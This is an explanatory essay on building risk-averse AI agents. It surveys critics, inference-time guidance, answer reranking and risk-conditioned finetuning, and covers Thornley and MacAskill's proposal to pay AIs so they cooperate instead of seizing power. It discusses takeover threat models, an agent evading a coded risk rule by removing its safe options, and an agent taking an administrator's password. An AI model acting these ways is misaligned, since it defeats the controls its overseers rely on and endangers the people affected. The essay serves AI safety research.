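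Suppose an agent can change its risk rule as one of its actions. Whether it predicts any benefit from the change depends on how its critic was trained. If the critic's training target is risk-neutral, its estimates are based on risk-neutral choices from the next step on, regardless of the rule the agent actually follows. The predicted later returns are then the same with or without the change, so the agent has no reason to make or resist it. If the target uses the agent's actual rule and the training experience includes such changes, the critic could learn that they alter later choices and predict a gain.

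Caution that is spread through a network's weights would be harder for an agent to locate, but also harder for designers to inspect. Designers could instead keep an explicit rule in code that the agent can't modify. The agent could still get around the rule, though. If it foresees that it will be cautious later, it could take an ordinary action now that removes the safe option, which would bind its choice as effectively as the trader's lock-in.

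## Can language-model agents be built this way?

Applying a risk rule at decision time requires a forecast, which most language-model agents do not have. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. An agent built on such a model chooses its actions, such as running a command or sending a message, by writing them out this way.

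### What happens to the critic

Some developers train a critic alongside the language model to predict the average return from each point in the text. The algorithm makes a token more likely if it led to a better result than the critic predicted. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that an imperfect critic used as a baseline like this makes the updates noisier but does not bias them.

The deployed model runs without the critic, so the critic can use information that is available only during training. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) gives the critic other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards, when it evaluates each token. Using that critic at deployment would require several scored attempts at every new task, which users don't supply.

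Many developers of language-model agents train no critic. According to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), accurate value models are so difficult and expensive to train at this scale that practitioners have moved to simpler methods, which give every token in an attempt the same credit. The paper argues for reviving critics, but as an aid to training. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains the critic by classification instead of regression, but still trains the actor to maximize expected return.

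Language is easier than robotics in one respect, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. A critic that scores texts can therefore score a candidate token by scoring the text with that token appended. The main obstacles are the computation needed to run the critic and uncertainty about what it has learned to predict.

### Distributions that only training uses

A few methods for language models do learn whole distributions. The critic in *DVPO* predicts quantiles of the return at every token, but the algorithm averages them into a single number before it updates the actor. DVPO is meant to cope with noisy rewards, and it seems to help. After training on science questions, models averaged 39.6% across science and mathematics tests with DVPO, compared with 37.3% with an ordinary critic.

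Even if a developer kept this critic, the tail-shaping terms in its loss function could make it underestimate the most extreme losses. *DFPO* (2026) also learns quantiles and compares successive predictions at each quantile level, again to guide training.

The robot model built by Amin and colleagues follows the same pattern. During training, the policy's input includes the value function's label for each recorded action, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". In deployment, the program supplies the positive label, and the policy produces a movement without using the value function. This training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks without any risk measure, presumably because the large penalty for a failed attempt also lowers the mean of the predicted distribution. A designer could compute the labels from that distribution's CVaR instead, but the resulting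 caution would be trained into the policy's weights.

### Steering a frozen model with a forecast

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, keep the forecast in use while the model writes. They leave the original language model unchanged and train a second, smaller network to predict the distribution of the final reward if the original model finishes the text. At each step, the program multiplies the original model's probability for a token by

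average of exp(z/η)

where z is a possible final reward and η sets how strongly the forecast steers the text. The smaller network learns from recorded outcomes, not from its own next prediction, and its forecasts do not depend on η. A user can therefore change η at run time without retraining.

In one test, a guiding network with 1 billion parameters raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems from 69.1% to 78.4%. A network of the same size raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems from 60.6% to 63.1%. In another test, pretraining had taught a model a bad shortcut for finding paths through a graph. Several methods of retraining the model failed to remove the shortcut, but guiding it with learned values at run time brought accuracy close to 100%.

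The formula depends on more than the mean, but it gives extra weight to good outcomes. It is exponential utility with the sign of λ reversed, which makes an agent seek risk. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which one branch of a text earns 0.1 for certain, and the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The second branch has half the mean of the first, but its certainty equivalent at η = 0.1 is about 0.70.

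That is sensible when the uncertainty comes from the model's own later tokens, because the guidance will keep operating and can steer the text to the ending that earns 1. But an agent that runs programs, trades or deals with people also faces random events it can't control. If the 5% were the odds of a lottery, the same formula would make the agent give up a guaranteed 0.1 for a worse gamble. The proof that the formula is optimal assumes that each action has only one possible result, so it doesn't cover these cases.

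Replacing the formula with CVaR would achieve little on these tasks. Each answer is right or wrong, so the reward is 1 or 0 and the probability of success describes the whole distribution. No sensible risk rule can then rank an option above one that is more likely to succeed. CVaR at 0.2 would even fail to distinguish between options with success rates of 80% or less, because it gives them all a score of 0.

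Cautious guidance exists for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in steps. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) leaves the pretrained model unchanged and steers it with value functions for a mixture of the mean cost and its CVaR. Like the static CVaR methods, it needs the right threshold, and with that threshold it can use existing risk-neutral samplers.

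### Choosing among finished answers

The closest thing to a cautious risk rule for language models comes from Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*. Their program chooses among complete answers instead of tokens:

1. The language model writes several candidate answers.
2. People rate each one, or a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) scores several reworded versions of it.
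3. The program computes each answer's certainty equivalent under exponential utility.
4. It returns the answer with the highest one.

Suppose four people rate one answer 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all four rate another 6.5. The first has the higher mean, 7, but at λ = 1 its certainty equivalent is about 2.4, so the program returns the second. A variant finds the answers whose certainty equivalents are close to the highest, then picks the one raters disagree about least.

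Zou and colleagues used one group of raters to choose the answers and another to judge the results. Compared with choosing by the highest mean, the variant raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and the average over the worst tenth of prompts from 6.73 to 7.62. On a model already trained to tolerate noisy preferences, it raised the worst-tenth average from 7.20 to 7.60 and barely changed the overall average. Estimating disagreement from reworded answers added at most about 3% to the running time.

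The risk here is that some people will dislike the answer. If every rater likes advice that later proves ruinous, the ratings show no spread and the rule does not flag the advice as risky. Distributional reward models have a similar limit. *DVPO* cites the Quantile Reward Model (2024), which predicts a distribution of scores to capture the ambiguity of human preferences. Such a model could avoid the need to collect many ratings, but it would still predict people's opinions of an answer, not its consequences.

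Reranking is also limited to the candidates the policy proposes. Suppose a language-model agent proposes the risky action 95% of the time and the safe one 5% of the time. If the program draws eight proposals, all eight are risky in 66% of decisions, and the rule has no safe action to pick. If further training cuts the safe action's share to 0.5%, all eight are risky in 96% of decisions. Token-level guidance has the same weakness because it multiplies the original model's probabilities, so a token the model almost never writes needs an enormous multiplier to become likely. A designer could avoid this by always adding a known safe option to the list of candidates, such as stopping to ask the user.

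### An adjustable risk level in the weights

Other researchers train the language model itself to be cautious. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* fixes the CVaR level before training. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) reapplies a risk measure at every token, as dynamic CVaR does at every step.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the risk level α after training. The CVaR is taken over the reward-model scores of possible responses to a prompt, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. A small network converts α into a mixture of several learned adjustments to the model's weights. This controlled the model more reliably than stating α in the prompt, and the single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each level. As with the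 navigation robot that took its risk level as an input, the effect of α depends on what the model learned in training.

### The case for AIs that are cautious about resources

Thornley and MacAskill, in their report for Forethought, want AI systems to be cautious about the money, computing power and other resources they control. They worry that an AI with goals its developers did not intend may have little to lose by trying to seize power, so they suggest paying it to cooperate. If the AI valued resources risk-neutrally and had an even chance of taking over the universe, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe.

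With exponential utility, a small payment is enough. Suppose the AI values wealth of w dollars at 1 − exp(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1. Rebellion succeeds with probability 0.5, so it is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will really pay it x dollars for cooperating, it cooperates when

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once x exceeds about $393. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is about 10 cents a day.

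The deal works only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so it would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain to win. Too much risk aversion can also make the deal fail. With ten times the risk aversion, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for any payment it had a 51% chance of receiving.

Most of the methods Thornley and MacAskill suggest change a model's weights. Developers could describe risk aversion in the documents they use to train an AI's character, or train the AI on its answers to hypothetical gambles. They could also let it choose between lotteries with real prizes, reward the choice that fits the intended utility function, and let it spend its winnings.

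The exception is a steering vector, a list of numbers that a program adds to the network's internal signals while the network runs. Like a risk rule, the vector stays outside the weights, and a developer can change its strength or remove it. But it pushes the network towards cautious behaviour without computing a risk measure, so developers have to test how large the effect is. The same vector might have a different effect if further training rearranged the internal signals.

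*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) tested such vectors on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Vectors made the standard way, by contrasting the network's signals on opposing examples, had little effect on the model's choices between gambles, but those fitted to the model's own measured risk preferences could make it bolder or more cautious. The experiments also examined the model's ratings of how risky real events are. A vector that shifts those ratings changes the model's forecast as well as its attitude to risk.

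Steering did worse than most of the training methods tested in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made Alibaba's Qwen3-8B cautious about small gambles, then offered it astronomically large ones. The untreated model chose the safe option, "Cooperate", 2% of the time. Steering raised this to 39%, training on preferred and rejected answers to 52%, and training on example answers to around 70%, the best result. So caution learned at small stakes carries over only in part.

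### Paying the agent during ordinary training

Thornley and MacAskill warn that other training could undo the caution an AI learns from lottery training, or make its behaviour unpredictable. Developers must devote most of training to making the AI capable, and that training may reward a different attitude to risk. The same problem applies to any caution trained into a model's weights.

Their answer is to pay the AI during capability training itself, with payments tied to its reward. They choose each payment so that the utility of the AI's wealth rises by a fixed multiple β of the discounted reward. Added up over an episode, this gives

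utility of final wealth = β × return + utility of starting wealth

A policy with a higher average return therefore always has a higher expected utility of wealth. For an AI that starts with nothing, with β = 0.1 and the utility function above, a return of 4 pays about $51 and a return of 8 pays about $161. Ordinary training scores a certain return of 4 the same as an even chance of 8 or 0. It therefore scores a certain $51 the same as a gamble worth $80 on average, which is the intended caution.

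The equation also shows that this training cannot distinguish an agent with the intended attitude to money from one that ignores money and cares only about reward, because both earn the same reward. The network could therefore learn either attitude. Lottery training does distinguish the two agents because it rewards particular choices about money, and developers could use both kinds of training.

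An agent learns nothing about risk from the payments when the return can take only two values, because the best policy is then to maximise the chance of the higher one. Many tasks for language models have only two possible returns. Thornley and MacAskill reply that penalties for long answers already create more than two values, and that developers could let the AI bet on its own success.

### What would the return have to measure?

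None of the systems above that learn or score a distribution forecasts the agent's resources or the harm it might do.

| System | What the distribution describes | Used at run time? | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DVPO* | Task reward | No | The mean, to train the actor |
| Amin and colleagues | Steps to success, with a penalty for failure | No | The mean, to label actions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Final reward, such as a correct answer | Yes | An exponential average that favours high rewards |
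| Zou and colleagues | Ratings of an answer | Yes | An exponential average that penalises low ratings |

Caution about task reward can even encourage the behaviour that worries Thornley and MacAskill. Suppose an agent can try to finish a job with its own permissions, which works 80% of the time, or take an administrator's password, which works 99% of the time. If the reward is 1 for finishing the job and 0 otherwise, the expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.99, but CVaR at 0.2 scores the options at 0 and 0.95. The cautious rule therefore favours taking the password by a wider margin than expected reward does.

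Thornley and MacAskill consider paying AIs in points that the developers control, which would be cheaper than paying them in money. They reject this because an AI could be cautious about points but close to risk-neutral about resources, and so might still gamble on seizing resources. Similarly, a risk rule applied to task reward could make an agent cautious about that reward but leave it close to risk-neutral about resources.

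To close this gap, a designer would need a critic that predicts resources or harm separately from task reward. The program could then use the mean of the task forecast and apply a risk-averse rule to the other forecast. An agent built this way would still attempt a proof when unsure it would succeed, but would refuse to steal when the outcome was uncertain. A resource forecast would have to extend beyond the current task, because Thornley and MacAskill count an AI's future payments as part of its wealth.

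The critic would also need examples of outcomes to learn from. Developers can record what happens when an agent overspends a budget or deletes a file in a test environment, but they can't safely let one attempt a takeover and record the result. For the largest gambles, the critic would have to extrapolate its forecasts from small incidents, much as a trained model has to extrapolate its caution from small bets.
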